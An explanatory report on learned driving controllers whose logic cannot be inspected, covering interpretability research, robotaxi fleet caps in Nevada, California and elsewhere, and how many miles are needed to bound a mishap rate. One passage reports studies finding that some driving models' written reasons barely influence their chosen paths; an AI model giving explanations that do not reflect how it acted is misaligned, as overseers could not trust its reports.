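# Deployment limits on learned controllers whose internal logic cannot be inspected

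## What is a learned controller, and why can its logic not be inspected?

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated trials, rather than from rules an engineer wrote, as in an ordinary controller. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are adjusted during training. In a car, it is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Companies such as Wayve already run learned controllers on public streets, as Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues noted in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026).

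Nobody can check a learned controller's weights line by line, the way an engineer checks a rulebook. Regulators and engineers therefore limit how many machines may use these controllers, how much of the traffic those machines may make up, where they may go, and how hard they may brake. Whether unreadable logic alone justifies a tighter limit is a separate and harder question.

### The control loop

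Every controller, learned or not, runs in the same loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a program computes a command, the brakes, motor or steering carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Following the car ahead in one lane is about the simplest driving task of this kind. It needs three measurements (the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead, and the difference between their speeds) and one command, an acceleration. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2019) simulates this loop in steps of 0.1 seconds.

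Each command from the controller changes what the sensors measure next, so small errors can build up. Engineers therefore distinguish open-loop tests, which compare the controller's output with a recording, from closed-loop tests, in which the output moves the vehicle. A good open-loop score is weaker evidence that the controller will work in use than a good closed-loop score.

### A formula and a network for the same job

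Traffic researchers often simulate drivers with a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, use it in this form:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap and $\Delta v$ the rate at which the gap is closing. The remaining letters are settings with plain meanings: desired speed $v_0$ (120 km/h), time headway $T$ (1.6 seconds), everyday acceleration $a$ (0.73 m/s²), comfortable braking $b$ (1.67 m/s²) and the gap $s_0$ that drivers leave at a standstill. The car accelerates towards its desired speed, and the last term in the bracket slows it as the gap shrinks relative to the desired gap $s^*$.

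A reviewer can work out by hand what this rule does only because each symbol in it has a known meaning. Setting the acceleration and the speed difference to zero gives the steady following gap, which at 60 km/h is a little over 27 metres plus the standstill gap. For a fast approach to a stopped car, Treiber and colleagues derive a braking rate of roughly $b_k^2/b$, where $b_k = v^2/2s$ is the constant deceleration that would only just avoid a collision. At 20 m/s with 150 metres left, $b_k$ is 1.3 m/s² and the rule brakes more gently, at about 1.1. With 100 metres left, $b_k$ is 2.0 and the rule brakes at 2.4, harder than strictly necessary, which brings the situation back under control. They trace this behaviour to the square in the braking term. With an exponent of one or less, the model starts to produce collisions. This analysis assumes perfect measurements, which a real car's radar does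 not provide.

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network for the same job. It takes the same three numbers and passes them to 30 units, each of which outputs a weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. It then combines the 30 results into one acceleration, which a final squashing function keeps between −3 and 3 m/s². The network has 151 adjustable constants, calculated from its published layout. They would fit on a single page, but that page would be nearly useless to a reviewer. None of the constants is the time headway. The limit of 3 m/s² is built into the layout, so it holds whatever the constants are. But someone has to run the network to find out what gap it keeps to the car ahead or how it responds to a stopped car.

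A network this small is hard but not impossible to inspect. Before the final squashing function, it is made of flat pieces, at most 4,526 of them for 30 units and three inputs. A reviewer with a computer could list them all, or run the network over a fine grid of speeds and gaps. But other controllers are much larger. The most accurate version in the same study also took in the previous second of driving and used 100 hidden units, or about 3,200 constants. It reproduced human following gaps with an 18% error, lower than the IDM's. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise controller with four layers of 64 units and more than 12,000 constants. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied takes a 512-by-512 colour image and turns it into some 390,000 intermediate numbers before it plans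 anything, and there are too many possible images for a grid to cover.

Learning from data can also produce a controller that people can read. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and *NOVA* (2026) used it to recover compact car-following laws from noisy recordings of human drivers. Such formulas are easier to analyze. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) notes that neural car-following models need additional theoretical methods before anyone can study their dynamics, such as whether a small disturbance grows as it passes back along a line of cars. Symbolic regression suits tasks with a handful of measured inputs, but not driving from camera images.

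### How training produces a controller

In imitation learning, engineers record human driving and adjust the network's weights until its output matches what the drivers did. In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands in a simulator, a reward function scores the result at each step, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards commands that lead to higher scores over time.

Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller this way to smooth stop-and-go waves on I-24 in Tennessee. Their reward subtracts points for fuel burned by the controlled car and the cars behind it, for strong acceleration, and for gaps that are too small or too large. In training, one controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers followed a replayed recording of a real car. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

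Imitation and reinforcement learning overlap in practice. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to recorded human driving, which is a form of imitation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes newer driving models that train on recordings while also scoring alternative paths for collisions and traffic-light compliance. It also calls the gap between simulated and real driving a foundational problem.

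With either method, the engineer writes a readable goal but never writes the rule. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) builds its reward from settings much like those of the IDM (desired speed, time gap, accelerations) and claims that this "partially" lifts the black-box nature of the network. That seems right to me only in that a reviewer can see from the reward what training aimed at. Tests have to establish how close the weights came to that goal.

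### Three sources of opacity

People call a program opaque for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *How the machine thinks: Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. For controllers, it helps to treat scale as a separate cause and to assume that the reviewer has the right training.

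A manufacturer may withhold its code as a trade secret. The IDM in a sealed box would be opaque in this sense, and a confidential inspection would solve this. A system may also be too large to review even though every line of it is legible. More reviewers would help, as would dividing the system into modules with clear interfaces. Finally, a controller's weights may be visible but not translate into rules. None of these remedies works in that case, because a reviewer who had all the weights would still learn little about the controller's logic. From here on, "opaque" refers to this last condition, in which engineers can record the internal computation but cannot turn it into rules that a reviewer could check.

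A commercial driving network often has all three problems. End-to-end models, which go from camera image to planned path in a single network, make the size problem worse because they remove the interfaces engineers once used to test each module, as Motzkus and Bernhard point out.

### What a reviewer can still examine

Reviewers with access can still inspect much of a learned controller. The training data show which situations it could have learned from. Lichtlé and colleagues trained theirs on four recorded trajectories in a one-lane simulation, so a reviewer would ask how it handles cars cutting in (they added lane changes for evaluation). Reviewers can also check what each input measures, in which units, and what range of commands the controller can produce. Test results show how it performs in the tested conditions. Anyone who can run the network can also change one input and watch the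 output. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from one driving model, the internal features they were tracking did not change, which suggests that the model had learned to drive without using that camera, even though the rear view matters when merging.

Interpretability research goes further and tries to name what happens inside the network. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) trained a model whose internal maps show which image regions contribute to a command. Much of the newer work uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", in the hope that each matches something a person can name. Gagvani and colleagues found groups of features that recovered the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, though this is less impressive because the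 planner receives that route as an input. In a more informative causal test, they amplified features that respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.172. All of this work was open-loop and used one camera. Motzkus and Bernhard found a specific flaw, a "car ahead" feature that influenced the traffic-light score, presumably because cars often queue at lights. But they consider a complete dictionary of features "generally not feasible". Work on robots points to a similar gap. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) decoded scene information from inside the models with over 99% success and traced the trouble to the later stage that produces actions. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the area "significantly underexplored".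 These methods can find individual faults, but they are a long way from certifying that none remain.

Some driving models write out a reason before they produce a path ("a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so slow down"), but the written reason may not show how the model chose the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasons of four such models and found that changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons, for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, and got nearly identical paths whenever images or motion history were available. One explanation, which *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives for some designs, is that the text and the path both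 come from the same visual features and the path never depends on the text. However, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a simulator benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which the reasoning of one model, Alpamayo 1.5, did shape its actions, while *CausalDriveBench* measured no such influence in the same model. Until someone resolves this conflict, a reviewer should treat a written reason as one more output to test.

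### Four kinds of limit

Because a learned controller's logic cannot be inspected, the available limits apply to its surroundings and its commands. A count, or fleet cap, is a legal or contractual maximum on the number of units in operation. A share limit restricts the fraction of units in a system, such as vehicles on a road, that learned controllers run. Operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather and times in which a controller may act. In road-vehicle rules, these conditions are called the operational design domain. Developers defend them with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

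The last kind limits how hard the controller may brake, accelerate or steer. Lichtlé and colleagues restrict their network to accelerations between −3 and 1.5 m/s², and a hand-written override applies the maximum permitted braking when an estimated time to collision falls to six seconds. Gagvani and colleagues' planner has a much looser limit of 8 m/s² and a maximum turning rate of one radian per second.

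A tight bound on braking prevents necessary hard braking as well as needless hard braking, unless another system on the car can brake harder. At 30 m/s, a car limited to braking at 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop, against about 56 metres at 8 m/s². The override keeps a gap of at least 30 metres when both cars travel at that speed, so if the leader braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it, even with an instant response.

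The number of vehicles with a learned controller is easy to confuse with their share of traffic. In a large city with 400,000 vehicles on the move, 100 vehicles with the same learned controller are one in 4,000, and other drivers will rarely meet them. In a small town with 1,000 vehicles on the move, the same 100 are a tenth of the traffic. Late at night, when only 300 vehicles are out, they are a third.

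A cap on the number of vehicles limits the expected number of mishaps, such as fatal crashes. If each vehicle drives the same distance at the same risk per kilometre, 100 vehicles will on average cause as many mishaps in the city as in the town. Effects on traffic flow depend on the vehicles' share of traffic. In simulated lines of 200 vehicles, Lichtlé and colleagues found that 20 controlled cars (10%) smoothed out most of the stop-and-go waves, and that eight (4%) smoothed out fewer. Eight cars spread over a whole city would have no visible effect on its traffic, but a fleet cap of eight would allow them to be either spread out like this or concentrated in one line.

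## What limits do regulators set today, and on what grounds?

Regulators limit robotaxis (taxis that an automated driving system runs with nobody at the wheel) mostly through permits, which can set any combination of fleet size, area, roads and speed. The permit rules in Nevada and California, and the vehicle laws of the United States and the EU, apply to any automated driving system, whether its controller is learned or written as readable rules. None of them gives a controller's opacity as the reason for a numerical limit.

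### Nevada's caps, from 10 vehicles to 5,000

The Nevada Transportation Authority set fleet caps of 65, 100, 10, 5,000 and 1,000 vehicles in Las Vegas within 14 months. The state agency also licenses limousines and tow trucks.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, came first, asking for no more than 100 vehicles in its first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). In June 2025 the Authority let Zoox start with 65 vehicles, for free rides only, while it considered the application. In its *Order and Permit* (2025), the Authority doesn't explain the 65-vehicle limit and relies on findings in an earlier interim approval. That August, an agency spokeswoman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox could run up to 100 vehicles and charge fares once it had submitted "several compliance items". An amendment of 16 July 2026 set the cap at 100.

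Tesla asked to operate up to 5,000 robotaxis in the first 12 months, anywhere in Clark County (which contains Las Vegas) and including two airports, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), dated 5 June. On 27 July the Authority issued an interim order allowing ten. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) quotes the order's terms. Tesla had to stay in the Las Vegas Strip corridor, inside a mapped area that the Authority approved, and could not pick up passengers within a quarter of a mile of Harry Reid International Airport. It also had to provide "appropriate human supervision" and report any crash, security incident or system failure within five working days.

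According to Popa, the order also barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. Fortune (2026) instead described a ban on driving faster than 45 mph, under which a car could still use a 65 mph road and hold up faster traffic.

On 20 August, 24 days after the interim order, the commissioners unanimously approved full permits for three companies. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced first-year caps of 5,000 for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber. EVWire reports that Tesla's new approval replaced the order for ten.

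| Date | Company | Vehicles requested | Cap | Type of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Zoox | 100 | 65 | Interim, free rides only |
| 16 July 2026 | Zoox | 100 | 100 | Amended permit |
| 27 July 2026 | Tesla | 5,000 | 10 | Interim, Strip corridor |
| 20 August 2026 | Tesla | 5,000 | 5,000 | Full, first 12 months |
| 20 August 2026 | Waymo | 1,000 | 1,000 | Full, first 12 months |
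| 20 August 2026 | Aviari | 1,000 | 1,000 | Full, first 12 months |

All four companies ended up with exactly the caps they had requested, though the two that held interim authority started with lower ones. So the final caps look like the applicants' own estimates, which the Authority accepted.

They are also loose estimates. Dnistran, in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*, quotes Tesla engineer Eric Early calling 5,000 "a ceiling for us" at the August meeting. Tesla's representatives said they would be very happy with 2,500 within a year. Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10*, a sharply critical article, put Tesla's whole unsupervised fleet in the United States at about 20 vehicles operating at once. On that count, a cap of ten would have allowed Tesla to expand by half. A cap of 5,000 is 250 times its national fleet, so it doesn't restrict Tesla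 yet.

### What changed between Tesla's two orders

Evidence from driving in Las Vegas can hardly explain a 500-fold increase. In August, Electrek still described Tesla's service there as upcoming. Even if all ten cars had started on 27 July and driven 200 miles a day, they would have covered only 48,000 miles by the meeting, far too few to show anything about fatal crashes. Evidence from Tesla's operations elsewhere could have played a part, but in its announcement the Authority cited none and gave no reason for the new number. According to Electrek, regulators had not publicly explained the earlier cut from 5,000 to 10 either.

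The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) includes a draft order for Waymo's permit, which gives some idea of what the Authority considered. The order rests on eight findings, which cover the filing of the application, a failed attempt by taxi companies to intervene, the Authority's jurisdiction, and Waymo's agreement to disclose its fares and submit its app for review. None concerns crashes, miles driven or test results. Before receiving the permit, Waymo must also provide an inspection affidavit for each vehicle and pay any outstanding fees.

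The change in Tesla's legal status is a better explanation, because its cap rose when a full permit replaced interim authority. Zoox's increase from 65 to 100 was similar. Safety may still have played a part in the interim order, since a cautious engineer might propose a first trial of ten supervised cars on slower roads in a small area. But that engineer would also want results from the trial before allowing 5,000 cars, and the Authority didn't wait for any.

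Tesla's application might contain evidence that outsiders can't see. The Livery Operator's Association, a trade group, demanded an unredacted copy. Its lawyers listed the subjects Tesla wanted to keep confidential, including automated-driving capabilities, staff training, prices and the initial rollout plan. Commissioner Louis Csoka reviewed the full application privately on 4 August and upheld every redaction. The public therefore can't check whether the plan supported a fleet of ten, 5,000 or something in between, because of the redactions rather than the opacity of the controller.

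### Who may set a number in Nevada

Nevada divides regulation of autonomous vehicles between two agencies. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), the Transportation Authority licenses companies that connect paying passengers to fully autonomous vehicles. Its regulations may not cover matters that belong to Chapter 482A, which deals with the vehicles' technology and puts the Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of requirements for automated driving systems. Because the Authority sets the fleet cap but not the standard for the controller, the cap is unlikely to reflect a judgment about whether the controller is safe.

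The permit sections of Chapter 706B set no maximum fleet size and give no method for calculating one. They require the Authority to issue a permit within 30 days once it has a completed application and determines that the company meets the requirements. The most likely basis for the caps is the Authority's general power to regulate these companies, and its Zoox permit is subject to whatever "terms, conditions and limitations" it attaches. But a company that met every listed requirement could reasonably ask on what grounds the Authority was capping its fleet below the number it had requested. The Authority avoids that argument by accepting the company's own number.

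After issuing a permit, the Authority can suspend or revoke it, and a company needs the Authority's approval to change the operating conditions or the mapped service area. State law restricts what local governments may regulate, but the county's aviation department decides whether robotaxis may serve the airport.

The crash reports that the chapter requires would be of limited help in setting the next cap. A company reports the number of crashes, along with the highest, lowest and average payouts for injuries and for property damage. The Authority uses these reports to decide whether the required insurance is sufficient. The reports don't have to include miles driven, so officials couldn't calculate a crash rate from them alone. The report on the first 12 months is due up to 13 months after the permit, when the first-year cap has already expired. To base the second-year cap on a full year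 of crashes per mile, officials will have to ask for more data than the chapter requires, and earlier.

### The taxi companies' objections

A group of taxi companies, which together run more than 1,000 cabs in Clark County, wanted the Authority to consider the matters it had left out. They opposed both the Waymo and Aviari applications. Nevada authorizes about 3,530 taxis in the county, and in their protest against Aviari the companies argued that the state limits this number because too many vehicles increase congestion, lower the quality of service and create economic pressure to operate unsafely. They argued that the same reasoning should apply to robotaxis, because a passenger in a robotaxi takes up as much road as a passenger in a cab. They also warned that thousands of employees could lose their jobs.

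They have an obvious interest in keeping competitors out, but their concern about the number of vehicles deserves a response. The three August permits allow 7,000 vehicles, about twice the number of authorized taxis.

Their safety objections relied on other companies' records. They cited Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove into closed highway construction zones, and a federal investigation into whether Tesla's software detects when sun glare or fog has blinded its cameras.

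Vaughn Hartung, chairman of the Nevada Transportation Authority, rejected the protest on 14 August without a hearing. In his order, he treated the taxi limit as part of a different chapter of state law, which Chapter 706B forbids the Authority to apply to robotaxi companies. He also refused to add up the fleets that different companies had requested in separate applications. On safety, he held that another operator's record is not a criterion for issuing Aviari's permit, and that the motor vehicle department is responsible for the automated driving technology.

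Hartung decided that the permit process did not cover whether 7,000 robotaxis would change traffic or whether the reported faults were important. He may well be right about the law, but he did not find that traffic would be unchanged or that the faults were unimportant. His safety ruling is also a poor fit for Aviari, because Uber plans to use vehicles from its partners Zoox and Hyundai's Motional, as Dnistran reports. When a company relies on other firms' driving systems, those firms' records are the most relevant.

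### A cap on companies is not a cap on controllers

Nevada caps each company's fleet separately. The current permits, including Zoox's for 100 vehicles, allow 7,100 in total, and each new applicant can raise that number. The Authority limits neither the total number of robotaxis nor their share of traffic.

The caps may not limit the number of copies of one controller either. Zoox has its own permit for 100 vehicles and may also supply cars for Aviari's fleet of up to 1,000. If both fleets ran the same Zoox software, a single defect could stop up to 1,100 vehicles at once. A limit meant to address that risk would count every vehicle running the same controller, regardless of who held the permit.

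### California's power to shrink a fleet

California has used a fleet cap to reduce a fleet already on the road. In August 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its active fleet while the department investigated several incidents involving Cruise in San Francisco, including a collision with a fire truck. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night.

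Eight days before the cut, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. California splits the work between agencies, as Nevada does, but in California the department that judges the driving technology also limited the fleet.

This cap is unusual because safety incidents prompted it. Even so, the department published no calculation to justify a half rather than a third or a tenth. Halving the fleet lowers the expected number of crashes but does not make the remaining cars safer. On 2 October, while the reduction was in force, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing an unreasonable risk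 to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information.

The state's rules of April 2026 make such cuts a regular tool by letting the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions without suspending the whole service. Companies move through staged permits, from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then public deployment, and must meet mileage requirements and submit a safety case. For an opaque controller, this arrangement is more useful than a single number set at the start. If a fleet has trouble only in heavy rain, the department can keep it off the road in those conditions, whereas halving the fleet would leave half the cars to make the same mistake.

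### Federal and European numbers

The US federal cap applies to vehicles that don't meet national safety standards. Many of those standards assume a human driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. Section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code allows exemptions on several grounds, such as testing a new safety feature or showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. On these grounds, a manufacturer may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in the United States in any 12-month period, and each exemption lasts up to two years.

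This rule affects Zoox, whose purpose-built vehicle has no steering wheel, much more than a company that installs its controller in an ordinary car. A Tesla Model Y already meets the standards as a car with a driver's seat, so the federal cap doesn't apply to it, however little anyone knows about its software. Two vehicles could run the same controller and face different limits because only one has a steering wheel. The safety comparison needed for an exemption involves evidence, but even if that evidence is good, only Congress can raise the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it.

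The EU's limit has a similar origin. Regulation 2022/1426 introduced technical approval for fully automated vehicles built in small series. Under the general law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer can put up to 1,500 passenger cars of one type into service each year through a simplified small-series approval. The same limit applies to low-volume sports cars with human drivers, and it is not based on how many vehicles a city's streets can safely hold.

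Both of these also limit the number of new vehicles per year, while the Nevada caps limit the size of the fleet. A manufacturer that added 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for two years would have 5,000 on the road if none were retired.

### London and China

A supervised trial in London has 15 vehicles, and it is disputed who has the power to cap a larger fleet. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a national permit for automated passenger services. Where a service resembles a taxi or private-hire car, the government needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. This gives the city a say in whether the service may operate, but the Act sets no limit on fleet size. A city worried about congestion would need more than a one-time veto, because the same initial request can lead to a fleet of 15 or 5,000.

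China has used limits that depend on staffing and speed. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued a guide that calls for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis. A company can therefore expand its fleet if it adds operators, and with 20 on duty it could run 60 taxis. The ratio directly affects how much help each taxi can get, but the guide doesn't base it on data about how often taxis need help.

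In December 2025 the industry ministry also approved two car models whose drivers may hand control to the system under certain conditions but must take it back when asked. It limited one to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and the other to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. These limits cover where and how fast the system may drive, so they still work if the number of cars grows.

### The grounds, sorted

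The table groups the limits by the ground that best explains them. Where officials gave no reason, we inferred the ground from how they arrived at the number.

| Ground | Limit | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | Cruise in 2023: 50 vehicles by day, 150 at night | Half the active fleet, after several incidents |
| Safety judgment, without published evidence for the number | China: three taxis per remote operator; 50 or 80 km/h for two car models | Ministry guide and individual approvals |
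| Congestion | No cap in Nevada; taxi companies asked the Authority to consider it | The Authority rejected the argument as outside its permit law |
| Jobs | No cap in Nevada; the same companies raised the risk | The Authority rejected their protest |
| Administrative default | Nevada's full permits: 100, 1,000 and 5,000 | The companies' own requests |
| Administrative default | Nevada's interim permits: 65 and 10 | No published derivation |
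| Administrative default | United States: 2,500 exempt vehicles a year | A fixed number in federal law |
| Administrative default | EU: 1,500 cars of one type a year | The general limit for small series |

No published risk calculation supports any of these numbers. The Cruise cap comes closest, but it was set by halving the company's fleet.

A cap based on risk would start with a particular mishap, such as a fatal crash, and the number of those mishaps per year that the regulator is prepared to tolerate. If $A$ is that number, $m$ the miles each vehicle drives in a year and $r$ the mishaps per mile, the largest fleet $N$ is

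$$N = \frac{A}{m\,r}$$

If each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year and the controller has one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Tesla's 5,000 vehicles would average 2.5 fatal crashes a year, and ten vehicles would average one every 200 years. A regulator could defend either cap with this formula, depending on $A$, but it would have to state $A$ publicly and show some evidence for $r$. That evidence is hard to get for an opaque controller, though the miles are easy to count.

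## How much can operating experience prove about a controller nobody can read?

We can count a controller's miles and mishaps without understanding it, so operating experience is the obvious evidence for the mishap rate $r$ in a fleet cap. A clean record puts an upper limit on $r$, but that limit falls slowly as the miles add up. A fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles just to show that its death rate matches that of human drivers, and strictly speaking it has to drive them all with the same software in the same conditions.

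### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a controller has the same small chance $r$ of a mishap in every mile, and the outcome of one mile has no influence on the next. The probability that it drives $T$ miles without a mishap is $(1-r)^T$, which is very nearly $e^{-rT}$. That comes to 37% when $T = 1/r$, and it drops to 5% at about $3/r$:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

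If a fleet has driven $T$ miles without a mishap, we can say with 95% confidence that its mishap rate is at most $3/T$ per mile. After ten million such miles, the limit is 3 mishaps per 10 million miles.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% probability of being safe. Claiming that also requires an estimate of how likely the controller was to be safe before testing.

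Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the bound to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. The human rate has since moved between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which puts the requirement at 214 to 272 million miles. (The test gets easier when human drivers get worse.)

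All of these figures are for a record with no deaths, which would show only that the controller is no worse than human drivers. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times the miles. One death during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and the requirement from 275 to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered a controller that causes deaths at a rate 20% lower than human drivers. Proving this advantage would take about 5 billion miles, because the two rates are so close.

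### The older argument from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. A common target for flight-control software is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same bound, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered ways to avoid needing so much testing and rejected them. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, but this also needed far too much testing. Another was to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Voting greatly increases reliability only if the programs fail independently, and at such low failure rates nobody can show by experiment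 that they do.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no view about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failing. To be confident that it will run without failure for a long period, that person needs a failure-free record much longer than that period, or evidence of another kind.

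Both papers were about software that engineers could read. A learned controller offers less evidence besides test results, but road vehicles have an easier target. At 30 mph, human driving results in about one death every 3 million hours, a rate some 300 times higher than the aviation target allows. A robotaxi company can also collect hours from thousands of vehicles at once. Testing alone is therefore feasible for cars, though very expensive, as long as the standard is no stricter than human driving.

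### What prior confidence is worth

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test miles with evidence from before the test. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible mishap rate. When there are few or no mishaps, the result depends heavily on that distribution, and no assessor can justify all of it. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a confidence $\theta$ that the rate meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lower limit on the rate, which is above zero because even a vehicle with a perfect controller can suffer a burst tyre. Infinitely many distributions fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after accounting for the test results.

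When nobody has died, that worst case is easy to picture. The favourable belief sits exactly at the goal and no better. The remaining doubt sits just above the claimed limit $p$, because testing would probably have exposed a much more dangerous controller already. After $n$ miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is

$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}$$

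If $p$ is the 2013 death rate for human drivers and the goal is 100 times lower, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, about the same as the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's simple bound requires. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

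The company saves the 206 million miles only by making a very strong claim, before any driving on public roads, that its system is probably 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the claim on a simpler safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. They also accept results from simulation and verification of the network itself, but note that nobody can yet prove such designs correct. If the controller is opaque, most of the prior confidence therefore has to come from parts of the vehicle that engineers can inspect.

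If one person dies, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.56 billion miles for the same 90% confidence and the same limit, over 20 times the original 69 million. The increase is this large because the assessor said only that the system probably meets its goal. Every system that meets the goal could therefore be almost perfect, in which case a single death is very strong evidence that this system doesn't meet it. An assessor with grounds for ruling out near-perfection would regain confidence after fewer miles.

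Both calculations assume each mile is an independent trial, but miles of real driving are not independent. A vehicle that meets heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row, and ten million miles in dry weather are not ten million independent samples of a year's driving. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which the outcome of one run can affect the next. In that model, unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, a long clean record eventually lowers confidence in the system, because the record starts to look like the result of a long stretch of easy conditions.

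### From a bound to a fleet cap

A regulator can turn the bound into a cap by putting $3/T$ in place of the unknown rate $r$ in the formula for the largest fleet, $N = A/(mr)$:

$$N = \frac{A\,T}{3\,m}$$

A robotaxi covers about 50,000 miles a year, which gives $m$. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts its total at 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, some 51 million more than Waymo (2026) reported three months earlier, and it has a little over 4,000 vehicles. With a budget $A$ of 0.1 mishaps a year, or one every ten years across the whole fleet, the caps are:

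| Mishap-free miles | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Fleet cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30 per 100 million miles | about 7 |
| 100 million | 3 per 100 million miles | 67 |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million miles | 200 |
| 7.5 billion | 0.04 per 100 million miles | 5,000 |

This approach treats the worst mishap rate compatible with the record as the true one, so a fleet at the cap should usually have fewer mishaps than its budget allows. If the mishap were a fatal crash, Tesla's Nevada cap of 5,000 vehicles would require a record of 7.5 billion miles without one. The interim cap of ten vehicles would require 15 million. Seven vehicles would take more than 800 years to extend a record from 10 million to 300 million miles, so a regulator that starts this way also needs a rule for raising the cap.

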